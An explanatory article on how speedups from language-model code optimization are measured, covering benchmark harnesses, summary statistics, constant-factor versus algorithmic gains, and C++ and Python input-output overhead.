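# Constant-factor and input-output tricks versus algorithmic gains in speedups produced by language models

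## How a program's speedup is measured

Program optimization means rewriting a working program so that it does the same job with less of some resource, usually time. Programmers long did this by hand or left it to compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. In the 2020s researchers began using language models, which take in a program as text and write out a changed version. Researchers report the result as a speedup, the original program's running time divided by the rewritten program's. A program that took 10 seconds and now takes 5 has a speedup of 2×. If it now takes 8 seconds, the speedup is 1.25×, and if it has slowed to 20 seconds, the speedup is 0.5×.

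A 2× speedup can come from a better algorithm, faster reading of the input, a compiler setting, a tighter arrangement of data in memory, or a quirk of the test that would disappear on another machine. Readers need to tell these causes apart to know whether the rewritten program will still be fast on ten times the data, and that is easier if they understand how researchers measure speedup.

### The test harness

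In the simplest setup, the model receives one program's source code and a one-line instruction. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), better known as PIE after its dataset, used "Given the program below, improve its performance". An automated test harness extracts the code from the model's answer, compiles it if necessary, runs it on a set of test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If they all match, the harness calculates the speedup by dividing the original program's running time by the new program's.

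Comparing outputs is called the equivalence check. It has to come first, because a program that skips the required work can be very fast. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to speed up assembly code (machine instructions in readable form). They point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every possible input. They use a finite set of tests instead, as does nearly everyone else, so "correct" in this literature means "passed the tests".

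Newer benchmarks test coding agents, which are models that can open and edit files and run commands. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 16 agents on 32 tasks adapted from scientific applications and supercomputing competitions, with eight hours for each task. An agent can run a public test as often as it likes. The test rebuilds the program, runs it on a couple of inputs and reports whether the outputs are right and how long the run took. After the agent finishes, a separate verifier rebuilds the submission and times it on private inputs, typically four, which are often larger than the public ones.

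Somebody also has to decide when the clock starts and stops. Liu and colleagues leave out the time it takes to build the program, but count the whole workflow after that, including, in some tasks, process startup and the loading of libraries. This choice limits what a local improvement can achieve. If one routine takes a fifth of the total time, making it infinitely fast leaves the other four fifths, and the speedup cannot exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25×. A benchmark that timed the routine alone would report an enormous number for the same edit. (Timings also vary from run to run, which is why the PIE study used a simulated processor in place of a real one.)

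The ratio can serve as a benchmark score for comparing models or as a reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts and the training procedure shifts it towards those that scored well. Wei and colleagues used it both ways. In their benchmark, a wrong rewrite counts as a speedup of 1×, because they reasoned that a user would keep the original program. In training, it gets a reward of 0. Using the ratio as a reward matters because training strengthens any kind of edit that raised it.

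### Summarizing many programs

A benchmark contains dozens or hundreds of programs, so researchers need to summarize the speedup ratios. Three statistics from the PIE study became widely used. For example, *Investigating Execution-Aware Language Models for Code Optimization* (Di Menna, Traini and colleagues, 2025) uses two of them unchanged, along with the percentage of correct programs.

The share of programs optimized, often written %Opt, is the percentage of test programs for which the rewrite is correct and achieves a speedup of at least 1.1×. It measures how often the model helped, but not by how much. Liu and colleagues instead report the shares that reach 1.25× and 2×, and *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark for code on a family of AI chips, generalizes the measure to the fraction of tasks with a speedup above any chosen threshold p.

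The mean speedup averages the ratios over all test programs, with every wrong or slower rewrite counted as 1.0. This convention assumes that the user can reject a bad rewrite and keep the original program, which is reasonable where a test suite exists to catch such rewrites. But it also gives a rewrite five times slower than the original the same score as one that runs at the original speed. *HPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of code for high-performance computing, instead gives an incorrect program a speedup of zero, so two papers can report different means for identical outputs.

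Under best-of-k scoring, the model writes k rewrites of each program, the harness tests and times them all, and only the fastest correct one counts. If a model has a 10% chance per attempt of finding a correct rewrite that runs 5× faster, and otherwise leaves the speed unchanged, its mean speedup with one attempt is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. With eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, about 57%, and the mean rises to 3.3, although the model is no better at programming. In the PIE study, the strongest fine-tuned model's speedup rose from 3.02× with one attempt to 6.86× with eight. A best-of-8 figure accurately describes a system that can run eight attempts and test and time them, but it is not comparable with a single attempt by another model or a person.

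A raw ratio also depends on how inefficient the original program was, since a careless program may leave room for a 100× speedup and a well-tuned one for only 1.1×. Some researchers therefore measure against an expert speedup, the speedup that human developers achieved on the same task. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from real performance fixes in open-source projects, counts a task as solved when the model's patch reaches at least 95% of the human developer's performance. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the expert's version the model closes. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's version 2 and the model's version 4, the model has closed 6 of the 8 seconds, or 75%. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranks each solution among those that human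 competitors submitted for the same problem.

### Five programs and one average

If a model achieves speedups of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 30 on a benchmark of five programs, the arithmetic mean is 6.94. This could be reported as "nearly 7× faster", although four of the five programs gained 50% or less and two gained nothing. The median, or middle value, is 1.2. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five speedups, is about 2.2. The harmonic mean, the number of programs divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their speedups, is about 1.4.

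Changing only the fifth program shows how far each summary depends on it.

| Statistic | Fifth program at 1.0× | at 30× | at 300× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.14 | 6.94 | 60.94 |
| Geometric mean | 1.12 | 2.22 | 3.52 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.11 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Share at least 10% faster | 40% | 60% | 60% |

Published results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. For several of the models Wei and colleagues tested, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of speedup are all 1.00× while the average is 1.02× or 1.03×, so all of the average gain came from fewer than a quarter of the programs.

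People have long disagreed about which mean to use when averaging speedups. When neither program is a natural baseline, the arithmetic mean can make each look faster than the other. Suppose program A takes half as long as program B on one task and twice as long on another. The speedups of A over B are 2 and 0.5, and those of B over A are 0.5 and 2. Both pairs average 1.25, so each program appears 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) uses it for this reason, since it compares correct patches with no natural baseline among them. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, recommends it wherever equal percentage changes should count equally.

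Shetty and colleagues object that the geometric mean is still too easy to inflate. If a patch makes one test ten times slower (0.1×) and another a thousand times faster, the geometric mean of the two speedups is 10. The harmonic mean is 0.2, and they use it to combine the tests within a task. If all the programs in a collection originally took the same time, the harmonic mean is the speedup of running them one after another, but few real collections are like that. If the program with the 30× speedup in the example originally took one second and the other four took 100 seconds each, the whole set would run only 1.15× faster. If the durations were reversed, it would run 15× faster. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects all three means as summaries of the speedups of different programs. It argues that the arithmetic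 and harmonic means give a program that runs for three seconds the same weight as one that runs for three days, and that the geometric mean suits successive speedups of a single program, whereas a benchmark consists of separate programs.

The choice of measure can change how agents rank. In Liu and colleagues' results, the agent built on Kimi K3 has a slightly higher geometric mean speedup than the one built on GPT-6.1 Sol (2.47× against 2.42×). Their main score is the average share of running time saved, which gives 0.5 for a 2× speedup, 0.97 for a 30× speedup, and 0 for a failure. GPT-6.1 Sol leads on that score, 49.2% to 42.5%, because it sped up more of the tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved larger speedups where it succeeded. No single number would have shown this difference in pattern. Each agent had only one run per task, so the small gap in the geometric mean may be due to chance.

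### What goes into a running time

Computer scientists use big-O notation to describe how a program's work grows with the size of its input. If T(n) is the number of steps on an input of size n, then T(n) is O(f(n)) when there are constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. Because c can be any constant, a program that needs 3n steps and one that needs 50n steps are both O(n). When the input doubles, the work of an O(n) method roughly doubles, that of an O(n²) method roughly quadruples, and that of an O(1) method stays the same. A standard example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to n, appears in both the PIE study and the survey *Language Models for Code Optimization* (Gong, Voskanyan and colleagues, 2025). A loop that adds the numbers one at a time is O(n), while the formula n(n + 1)/2 is O(1) because it gives the same answer in three operations for any n.

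An optimizing compiler tries to make a program faster or smaller as it translates the source code. GCC, a widely used free compiler for C and C++, has a series of optimization settings. The manual section *Options That Control Optimization* says that with none of them switched on, GCC aims to limit the work of compiling and keep debugging predictable. Switching them on makes the program faster or smaller, but compilation takes longer and debugging is harder. A teaching handout from the Max Planck Institute Magdeburg describes -O2 as the level with nearly all the optimizations that do not trade space for speed. It describes -O3 as the aggressive level, which among other things copies the bodies of small functions into the places that call them and usually produces a larger program. Compilers mostly improve the steps of the method the programmer chose. They can recognize a few simple patterns,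 and some will replace the summing loop above with its formula, but they do not in general find a better algorithm.

A speedup's baseline includes the compiler setting. An edit that does by hand what -O3 already does will show up as a gain over a baseline compiled without optimization, but not over one compiled at -O3. Shypula and colleagues compiled every program at -O3 so that any gain they reported would be beyond what the compiler achieves, and Wei and colleagues gave their models GCC's -O3 output as the starting point.

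By default, a running program receives text through standard input and sends it out through standard output, and a user or a script can connect these channels to a keyboard, a screen or a file. Programs written for programming competitions, which both the PIE and the SuperCoder studies draw on, typically use no other channels. The harness feeds a test case into standard input and compares the text from standard output with the right answer. The measured running time includes this input and output, so turning a million characters into numbers counts towards it just as the calculation does. In the summing program, once the formula has replaced the loop, nearly all the remaining time goes to starting up, reading n and printing the result.

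A rewrite can change the method, the individual steps, the compiler settings and the handling of data at once, and the effects of these changes can depend on one another. Liu and colleagues measured the changes in one agent's rewrite of QiboTN, a program that simulates quantum circuits, separately. Loading certain libraries later made the original program only 1.01× faster. After another change sent more circuits to a simulator that did not need those libraries, loading them later made the program about 6.4× faster, and the two changes together made it nearly 10× faster. The harness had reported one ratio for the whole rewrite, which did not show which change had produced the speedup.

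## Algorithmic gains and constant-factor gains

A rewritten program can be faster because its work grows more slowly with the size of the input, or because it does the same work more cheaply. A simple model of running time makes the difference exact. If n is the size of the input, the running time is roughly

T(n) = c·f(n) + d

where f(n) is the number of steps the method needs, c is the average time per step, and d is a fixed cost, such as starting the program, that is the same for every input. For a program that compares every item in a list with every other item, f(n) is about n².

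A constant-factor gain lowers c and leaves the growth of f unchanged. Halving the number of steps at every size also counts as lowering c, because it has the same effect on T(n) as making each step take half the time. An algorithmic gain replaces f with a function g that grows more slowly, meaning that f(n)/g(n) rises without limit as n increases. An edit can also lower only d, the fixed part of the running time.

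The speedup then depends on n. With subscript 1 for the original program and 2 for the rewritten one, it is

S(n) = (c₁·f(n) + d₁) / (c₂·g(n) + d₂)

If f and g are the same, S(n) approaches c₁/c₂ as the input grows. If g grows more slowly than f, S(n) keeps rising. If the programs differ only in d, S(n) falls towards 1.

### Timing at several input sizes

A practical test based on these three patterns is to time both programs at several input sizes and see how the ratio of their running times changes. Suppose a program takes 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) for each of n² steps, plus 10 milliseconds to start. One edit makes each step five times faster. Another switches to a method with n·log₂ n steps, each taking ten times as long as a step in the original. A third cuts the startup time to 1 millisecond.

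| Input size n | Original time | Steps 5× cheaper | n·log₂ n method | Faster startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 ms | 1.7× | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| 10,000 | 1.01 s | 4.8× | 43× | 1.01× |
| 100,000 | 100 s | 5.0× | 568× | 1.00× |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 hours | 5.0× | about 5,000× | 1.00× |

A benchmark with only 1,000-item inputs would give the three edits almost the same score. At a million items, one edit gives no benefit and another cuts the runtime from 2.8 hours to 2 seconds.

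The test can mislead. In the table, the speedup from faster steps rises from 1.7× to 4.8× between the first two sizes, because startup takes up half the original's running time at n = 1,000 and hides most of the gain. Someone who stopped at 10,000 might mistake this for an algorithmic gain. The largest inputs therefore have to take much longer than startup, or the tester has to time a trivial input and subtract the result from both programs' running times. The time per step can also change with size, since a computer reaches data more slowly once they no longer fit in the processor's cache, a small fast memory. An edit that uses the cache better may then give a larger speedup as inputs grow, until it levels off again.

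*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), a study of the history of algorithms, uses a theoretical version of the same ratio. It defines the improvement from one algorithm to another as the number of operations the old one needs at input size n divided by the number the new one needs. Going from n steps to log₂ n steps is a 2× improvement at n = 4 and a 4× improvement at n = 16. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored point closest to a given one, Sherry and Thompson put the improvement at 15× for a hundred points and about 4 million× for a hundred million.

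### Hard cases

Some edits are easy to classify as algorithmic or constant-factor. In the PIE study, Shypula and colleagues show a program that prints a run of consecutive numbers and checks, on each pass through its loop, whether it has reached the last one. The model's version splits the loop so that the check is unnecessary. Both versions print the same number of values, so any speedup comes from reducing the time per step. Several of the other pairs in the study are harder to classify.

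One program reads n pairs of numbers and finds the largest first number and the smallest second number. The original stores all the numbers, sorts both lists and takes the values at the ends. The model's version keeps a running maximum and minimum as it reads, which reduces the work from O(n log n) to O(n). This is an algorithmic gain by definition, but the advantage grows only with log₂ n, which doubles from about 10 to about 20 when n goes from a thousand to a million. Both programs also have to read all the pairs. If reading a pair takes as long as 20 sorting steps, the speedup is 1.5× at a thousand pairs and 2.0× at a million. Timings at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pairs would give 1.50×, 1.55× and 1.60×, which is easy to mistake for a constant speedup with some noise. The model also replaced the program's input and output routines with faster ones, so the measured speedup combines the effects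 of both changes.

This case bears on the claim in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer's essay about large speedups from practice, that improvements in big-O are either useless or very large, typically 1,000× or more, and rarely help just a little. In one of the essay's examples, a calculation on a network of friends went from n⁴ steps to n², a gain of 250,000× for a person with 500 friends. The claim fits cases like this, where a whole factor of n disappears. Removing a sort eliminates only a factor of log n, so the gain is normally small.

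**A table that was always full.** Another program computes the factorial of n, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n, and prints its remainder after division by a large prime. The original fills a table with the answers for every number up to about 100,000 and then looks up the one it needs. The model's version multiplies only up to n. As a function of n, the original does a fixed amount of work, O(1), and the rewrite is O(n). The growth has become worse, yet the rewrite never does more work than the original for any input the original can handle. It does about 10,000 times fewer multiplications at n = 10, 100 times fewer at n = 1,000 and the same number at n = 100,000. (The measured speedup would be much smaller, since 100,000 multiplications take a modern processor roughly a millisecond or less, comparable to the time needed to start a program.)

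The apparent worsening comes from the choice of variable. The original program handles inputs only up to the size of its table, and accepting larger inputs would require a larger table, so the program's work grows with the largest n it allows. The edit removes wasted fixed work, and its value depends on which inputs the tests contain and how many answers the program has to give. If the program had to print thousands of factorials in one run, the table would be the better method.

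A third pair has the same structure. The program prints the 2k − 1 consecutive numbers centred on x. The original finds x by counting up from −1,000,000, while the model's version starts at the first number to print. This saves up to two million steps, but those steps are a smaller share of the total as k grows, so the speedup falls with k even though most programmers would call the new method better.

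A binary indexed tree stores partial sums of a list, so it can change an entry or add up the first n entries in about log₂ n steps. A plain array changes an entry in one step but needs n steps for the sum. Shypula and colleagues list the replacement of such trees by simpler constructs among their model's algorithmic changes. They give no code for it, and the classification depends on the code. If all the changes to the list come before the first sum, the program can compute running totals once and look up each sum in a single step, so dropping the tree is an algorithmic gain. If changes and sums alternate, the plain array is asymptotically worse, but it can still be faster on small inputs because each of its steps takes less time. Suppose each step in the tree takes 5 nanoseconds and adding one array element takes 0.25. A sum over 64 entries then takes 30 nanoseconds with the tree and 16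 with the array, while a sum over 10,000 entries takes about 66 with the tree and 2,500 with the array. The array is faster up to about 140 entries, so on a test set with only short lists, replacing the tree would count as a speedup even though it makes sums over 10,000 entries 38 times slower.

Programming competitions state limits on the input, such as n ≤ 100,000. Strictly speaking, this makes every correct program O(1), because a program that accepts only finitely many inputs and finishes on all of them has a longest running time, which can serve as the constant in the definition of big-O. Sorting, summing and searching through every pair are then all in the same class.

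This problem arises in one of the PIE pairs. Given A, B and C, the program must decide whether some whole numbers i and j satisfy A·i − B·j = C. The original tries every i and j below 1,000, which is a million combinations whatever the input. Shypula and colleagues write its complexity as O(10⁶), which formally means the same as O(1), and that of the model's version as O(B). Read literally, this is again a change for the worse. It is more sensible to compare the programs with i and j running up to a variable limit N. The original would then need N² steps and the rewrite at most N, so this is an algorithmic gain. But a test set that stays within the old limits cannot show how the speedup would grow with N.

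### Mathematical reformulation

The rewrite in the last example works because the remainders of A·i after division by B repeat every B values of i. Some i and j satisfy the equation exactly when one of these remainders is C, so it is enough to try i from 0 to B − 1. Shypula and colleagues point out that the model could have done better by stopping at the first success. That would save time only when the answer is yes. A larger gain would come from using the fact that the equation has a solution exactly when the greatest common divisor of A and B divides C. Euclid's algorithm finds that divisor in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the inputs.

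Some mathematical insights change how the work grows with input size, while others only reduce it by a constant factor. Suppose a program checks whether n is prime by dividing it by every smaller number. Even numbers above 2 are never prime, so the program can skip even divisors above 2, a constant-factor gain that halves the work at every size. A number that is not prime always has a divisor between 2 and its square root, so the program can also stop at the square root. That reduces the work from n steps to √n, a speedup of 1,000 for numbers around a million and of a million for numbers around a trillion. A model's explanation might describe either edit as "used a mathematical property".

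### How large a constant factor can be

A constant factor can be arbitrarily large. A well-known illustration is a matrix multiplication example from an MIT course on software performance. "There's Plenty of Room at the Top" (Leiserson et al., 2020), published in *Science*, uses a version of it. The figures below are from Chen's 2025 lecture for the course, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*.

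The task is to multiply two tables of numbers, each with n = 4,096 rows and columns. The ordinary method finds each entry of the result by multiplying the numbers in a row of one table by the matching numbers in a column of the other and adding up the products. This needs n³ multiplications, about 69 billion, and nearly as many additions. The machine has 18 processor cores.

| Version | Running time (s) | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python |
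|---|---|---|---|
| Three nested loops in Python | 21,041.67 | | 1× |
| The same loops in Java | 2,387.32 | 8.81× | 9× |
| The same loops in C | 1,155.77 | 2.07× | 18× |
| Loops in a different order | 177.68 | 6.50× | 118× |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 54.63 | 3.25× | 385× |
| Loops run in parallel on 18 cores | 3.04 | 17.97× | 6,921× |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 1.30 | 2.35× | 16,197× |
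| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.87× | 30,272× |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.76× | 53,292× |

The running time falls from nearly six hours to less than half a second, although every version does the same n³ multiplications. In the model, c falls from about 306 nanoseconds per multiplication to about 0.006. No single step gains more than 18×, but the gains multiply. C is faster than Python because it runs directly as machine code, while Python interprets each statement as it goes. A different loop order makes better use of the cache, and vector instructions handle several numbers at once. Chen's class tried three ways of spreading the loops over the cores, and the running times ranged from 3.18 seconds to 531.71. The slowest took almost ten times as long as using a single core.

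The divide-and-conquer version looks the most like a new algorithm. It cuts each matrix into four quarters, multiplies the quarters recursively and adds the results. But it needs eight products of half-size matrices, and 8·(n/2)³ is still n³. It is faster because the small blocks fit in the cache. Although it would ordinarily be called a different algorithm, its speedup is a constant-factor gain by the definition above.

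Reordering loops can also produce an algorithmic gain, as an example in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* shows. A translation program counted how often each French word occurred in the same sentence pair as each English word. For each of about 900 million possible word pairs, it searched 100,000 sentence pairs. With the sentences in the outer loop, the program only has to look at word pairs that occur together, which reduces 90 trillion checks to about 10 million. The full gain also requires a data structure that stores only those pairs. In the matrix example, reordering the loops leaves the number of multiplications unchanged. Both edits are loop reorderings, and only a count of the steps or a scaling test can reveal the difference.

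Much of the 53,292× speedup comes from using Python as the baseline. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) warned that Python is so badly suited to this problem that comparisons with it give very exaggerated results. Chen similarly calls matrix multiplication an exception, noting that other programs start from a better baseline and have less room to improve. Measured from the C version with well-ordered loops and compiler optimization on, the remaining steps still gain 140×, but a factor of 18 of that comes from using all the cores. A benchmark that restricts programs to one core would therefore show less than a tenth of the 140×.

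Constant-factor gains also depend on the machine. In *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, Schardl (2023) repeated the last steps on a newer 48-core computer. Letting the compiler use vector instructions gave a speedup of only about 1.2×, compared with 1.87× on the older machine. A redesigned hand-written version finished in 0.052 seconds, 21 times faster than plain divide and conquer. It was faster than Intel's professional library when both used all 48 cores, but slower on 24.

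Schardl also found that other terms of the running time became noticeable as c shrank. The first multiplication in a run was slower than later ones, and Intel's library, which took 0.41 seconds in the original comparison, took about 0.30 when called repeatedly. His hand-written code copies small blocks of the matrices into a convenient layout before multiplying them. Copying time grows with the square of the block size and multiplying time with the cube, so in theory the copying hardly matters, but it became noticeable once he had tuned the multiplication.

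### Gains that appear only at enormous sizes

Matrix multiplication also has true algorithmic improvements, but they have the opposite problem. In 1969 Volker Strassen discovered a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, but it requires 18 additions, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). Applying this method recursively to quarters of larger matrices reduces the growth of the work from n³ to about n^2.81.

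Strassen's method is an algorithmic gain by any definition, since its advantage over the ordinary method grows without limit as n increases. But the growth is slow, at most a factor of 8/7, or 14%, each time n doubles. Counting additions as well as multiplications, Strassen's method carried all the way down to single numbers does more arithmetic than the ordinary method until n reaches about 1,000. At n = 4,096, the size in the MIT example, the ordinary method does about 1.4 times as much arithmetic. Programmers can reduce the arithmetic further by switching to the ordinary method for small blocks, and well-built versions are faster on real machines. But at the same size, changing the loop order gained 6.5× without changing the arithmetic.

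Later methods lower the exponent further but raise the constant. Sherry and Thompson note that, as far as they know, nobody has implemented the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors, because the constants are so large. An algorithm that is faster in theory beyond some input size can therefore be slower at every size anyone will ever use. A program rewritten to use such an algorithm would fail the scaling test on any input that fits in a computer.

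### How much algorithms have improved

The historical record does not support the view that algorithmic gains are mostly of theoretical interest, though Strassen's method might suggest it. Sherry and Thompson collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is a set of algorithms that solve the same problem exactly. For each family, they recorded every improvement in how the work grows with input size in the worst case. They then compared the average yearly gain with the improvement in computer hardware, measured by a standard processor benchmark.

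They found that nearly half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a polynomial-time algorithm had replaced an exponential-time one. Gains were larger for larger problems. Algorithms had improved faster than hardware in 18% of families for n = 1,000, 30% for n = 1 million and 43% for n = 1 billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those sizes, and it improved faster than hardware only when n reached about a trillion.

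One example is finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps. Within five years, others had found methods that took about n², then n·log n, then n steps. The last method takes about a million times fewer steps than the first on a list of a thousand numbers, and about a trillion times fewer on a list of a million, a far larger gain than any compiler setting or change of programming language gives.

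Sherry and Thompson mostly count steps without their constants, which would be misleading if better algorithms usually had much larger constants. To check, they calculated the number of steps with constants for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the improvements were nearly the same. Coppersmith–Winograd therefore seems to be an exception, though they caution that the families they could not measure may be those with the largest constants.

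However, their check counts steps in a written description of the algorithm and implicitly assumes that all steps take the same time. That assumption can be far off. The nine versions in the matrix example do the same number of multiplications, yet their running times differ by up to a factor of 53,292. None of them counts as an improvement under Sherry and Thompson's rules, which exclude parallel versions and anything else that leaves the growth of the work unchanged. Their study therefore measures gains from better methods and leaves out gains from better use of the machine, such as those in the matrix example.

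Leiserson, Tao Schardl and Thompson argue in IEEE Spectrum's *Software Engineering Can Save Us From the End of Moore's Law* that, for most companies, making better use of the machine is the more practical way to speed up programs. In their view, programmers relied on faster chips for decades and let inefficiency build up. In their example, a program has twenty layers of general-purpose code, each 80% as efficient as a custom solution. The losses multiply, so the program ends up about 100 times slower than it could be (0.8²⁰ is about 1/87), even though no single layer looks especially wasteful.

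Whether an algorithmic gain beats a constant-factor gain depends on the size of the input. Suppose one program needs n² steps but has the full 53,292× constant-factor speedup from the matrix example, while another needs n·log₂ n steps and has none of that speedup. The second program is about 70 times slower on ten thousand items, equally fast at a little over one million, and about 70 times faster at a hundred million.

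## Input and output time

A short program often spends most of its time reading its input and printing its answers. Truu (2021), in *Measuring the Overhead of C++ iostreams*, describes how this hides the difference between algorithms. Truu is a jury member at the Estonian Olympiad in Informatics, where the ranking depends partly on speed and the jury wants to tell an O(N) solution from an O(N²) one. For an input of N numbers, the two running times are roughly

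A + B·N + C·N and A + B·N + C·N²

where A is the startup time, B is the time to read and write one number, and C is the time for one step of the calculation. B is typically much larger than C. If B is 1,000 nanoseconds and C is 1, the quadratic program takes only twice as long as the linear one at N = 1,000, leaving A aside. If B falls to 100 nanoseconds, it takes 11 times as long. B also depends on technical details that have nothing to do with the algorithm, such as which library functions the programmer chose.

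### How a C++ program reads a number

A program can reach a file or a terminal only through a system call, which passes control to the operating system's kernel and back. A system call for one byte takes nearly as long as one for a few thousand bytes. Libraries therefore read input in blocks, store each block in a buffer (a reserved area of memory) and return small pieces from it. They also collect output in a buffer, and flushing the buffer means sending its contents to the kernel with a system call.

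C++ programs usually read with cin and print with cout, but they can also use C's scanf and printf. By default, C++ synchronizes the two pairs so that mixed reads and writes happen in the right order, according to USACO Guide, a training site for the USA Computing Olympiad. In GCC's library, a synchronized cin has no buffer of its own and gets each character through a separate call to the C library, so reading a nine-digit number takes about ten calls.

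C++ also ties cin to cout, so each read first flushes any waiting output. This is useful when a program prints "Enter name:" and waits for a reply, because otherwise the prompt might not appear on the screen. But a program that reads a million numbers and prints a result after each one may make a million system calls to write a few bytes each.

Many programmers end each line of output with `endl`, which writes a newline and then flushes the output buffer. The character `'\n'` produces the same text without the flush.

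The program must also convert the characters it reads into numbers. The general-purpose routine behind cin checks the number base and the local conventions for writing numbers, and detects values that are malformed or too large. The scanf function does similar work and also interprets its format string (such as "%d" for a whole number) on every call.

### Faster reading, from mild to drastic

The smallest fix is to add two lines at the start of the program, `ios::sync_with_stdio(false)` and `cin.tie(nullptr)`, which switch off the synchronization and the tie. Truu timed programs that copied 20 million numbers from input to output, compiled with GCC 9.2.0 at -O2 on Ubuntu 20.04. With files as input and output, default cin and cout took about 11 times as long as scanf and printf. Switching off only the synchronization reduced this to about 9 times, and switching off only the tie reduced it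 to between 1.5 and 2 times. With both off, cin and cout were 10–20% faster than scanf and printf. Using endl instead of `'\n'` mattered only with both off, when it doubled the running time. It did not matter with the tie on because the reads were already flushing the output constantly.

With these two lines, a program that mixes C and C++ input and output functions may read or print things in the wrong order, and an interactive program has to flush its prompts itself. Tests that feed in a file and compare the final output usually won't reveal a missing flush.

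The next remedy is to replace cin and cout with scanf and printf, which avoids the synchronization and the tie but not the general-purpose parsing. Language models often make this edit. In an example from *PerfCoder* (2025), a study of models that explain their optimizations, a rewrite that mainly made this swap ran 2.20× faster. Truu's results suggest that the two-line remedy would have sped up the program at least as much, although the best choice varies with the compiler.

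A hand-written parser goes further. It reads one character at a time with getchar and builds up the number by multiplying the total so far by 10 and adding the next digit, so "4096" becomes 4, 40, 409 and then 4096. It is fast because it skips most of the checks. One of the competition programs that Shypula and colleagues print contains such a function, which skips spaces and newlines before a number but would misread one that followed a tab. (The program never calls it and reads with cin.)

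The most drastic of these remedies is to read the whole input into one large array with a single call to fread, then parse the array with hand-written code. This leaves very few system calls and no library call per character. The programmer purplesyringa argues that the two-line remedy helps much less than its reputation suggests, because cin still has the overhead of its general-purpose design, and that even the usual ready-made fast readers are slower than they could be because they process the input in blocks.

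### Published timings

A commenter on dario-dsa's blog at Codeforces, a programming competition site, timed most of these methods with MinGW 4.8, a Windows version of GCC, on an Intel 3770K processor. The input had 200,000 lines of two integers each. The last two columns are calculated from the timings.

| Method | Time for 400,000 numbers | Time per number | Speedup over default cin |
|---|---|---|---|
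| cin, default settings | 540 ms | 1,350 ns | 1× |
| scanf, two numbers per call | 330 ms | 825 ns | 1.6× |
| getchar with own parser | 170 ms | 425 ns | 3.2× |
| One line at a time, library parser (atoi) | 110 ms | 275 ns | 4.9× |
| cin, synchronization off | 100 ms | 250 ns | 5.4× |
| One line at a time, own parser | 50 ms | 125 ns | 10.8× |
| Whole input with fread, own parser | 30 ms | 75 ns | 18× |

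At these rates, reading a million numbers would take 1.35 seconds with default cin and 0.075 seconds with fread. Turning off synchronization in cin is a smaller change than switching to scanf or a getchar parser, but it is faster here, probably because getchar locks the input against other threads on every call.

The timings are more than ten years old, and the commenter did not give the compiler's optimization level. Other measurements show the same main effect. MikeMirzayanov found that switching off synchronization made a program that summed a million numbers 4.5× faster with MinGW 4.4.1, but gave no gain with Microsoft's Visual C++ 9.0. yak_ex had a contest program that exceeded the time limit when reading 2.25 million numbers with cin, but passed after a switch to scanf. yak_ex also found that turning off synchronization helped with GCC but not with Microsoft's compiler, so the speedup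 from this one-line edit depends on the compiler.

The USACO Guide's test also includes output. The program reads about a million nine-digit numbers (roughly 10 MB) and prints the running total after each one. The guide doesn't specify the compiler or machine, so only the ratios between the times are of much use.

| Language | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | cin and cout with endl | 5.8 s |
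| C++ | the same, with the two lines added | 5.0 s |
| C++ | scanf and printf | 0.52 s |
| C++ | cin and cout with the two lines and `'\n'` | 0.41 s |
| C++ | fread and fwrite | 0.17 s |
| Python | input and print | 18.9 s |
| Python | sys.stdin.readline and print | 2.9 s |
| Python | sys.stdin.readline and sys.stdout.write | 2.4 s |

The two lines have very little effect here while endl still flushes after every number. Replacing endl as well makes the program 12× faster than with the two lines alone. Truu measured only a factor of 2, but in programs that printed 10 or 20 numbers per line and so flushed less often.

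The Python versions have the same problem. The standard interpreter's input function flushes buffered output before each read, as a tied cin does, and replacing it with sys.stdin.readline accounts for nearly all of the 8× gain. Python programmers can also read all the input at once with sys.stdin.buffer.read(), the closest equivalent of fread, and then split the result.

### When fast I/O helps

The speedup from faster I/O depends on how much other work the program does. Suppose a program takes 1 millisecond to start and each step of its calculation takes 1 nanosecond. The table shows the speedup from replacing default cin (1,350 nanoseconds per number, as measured above) with fread and a hand-written parser (75 nanoseconds per number).

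| Numbers in the input | Program with N steps | Program with N² steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01× | 1.01× |
| 1,000 | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| 100,000 | 16× | 1.01× |
| 1,000,000 | 18× | 1.00× |

Neither program runs faster on ten numbers. As the input grows, the linear program's speedup levels off at about 18×, as a constant-factor gain should. The quadratic program's speedup disappears because reading time becomes negligible next to the calculation.

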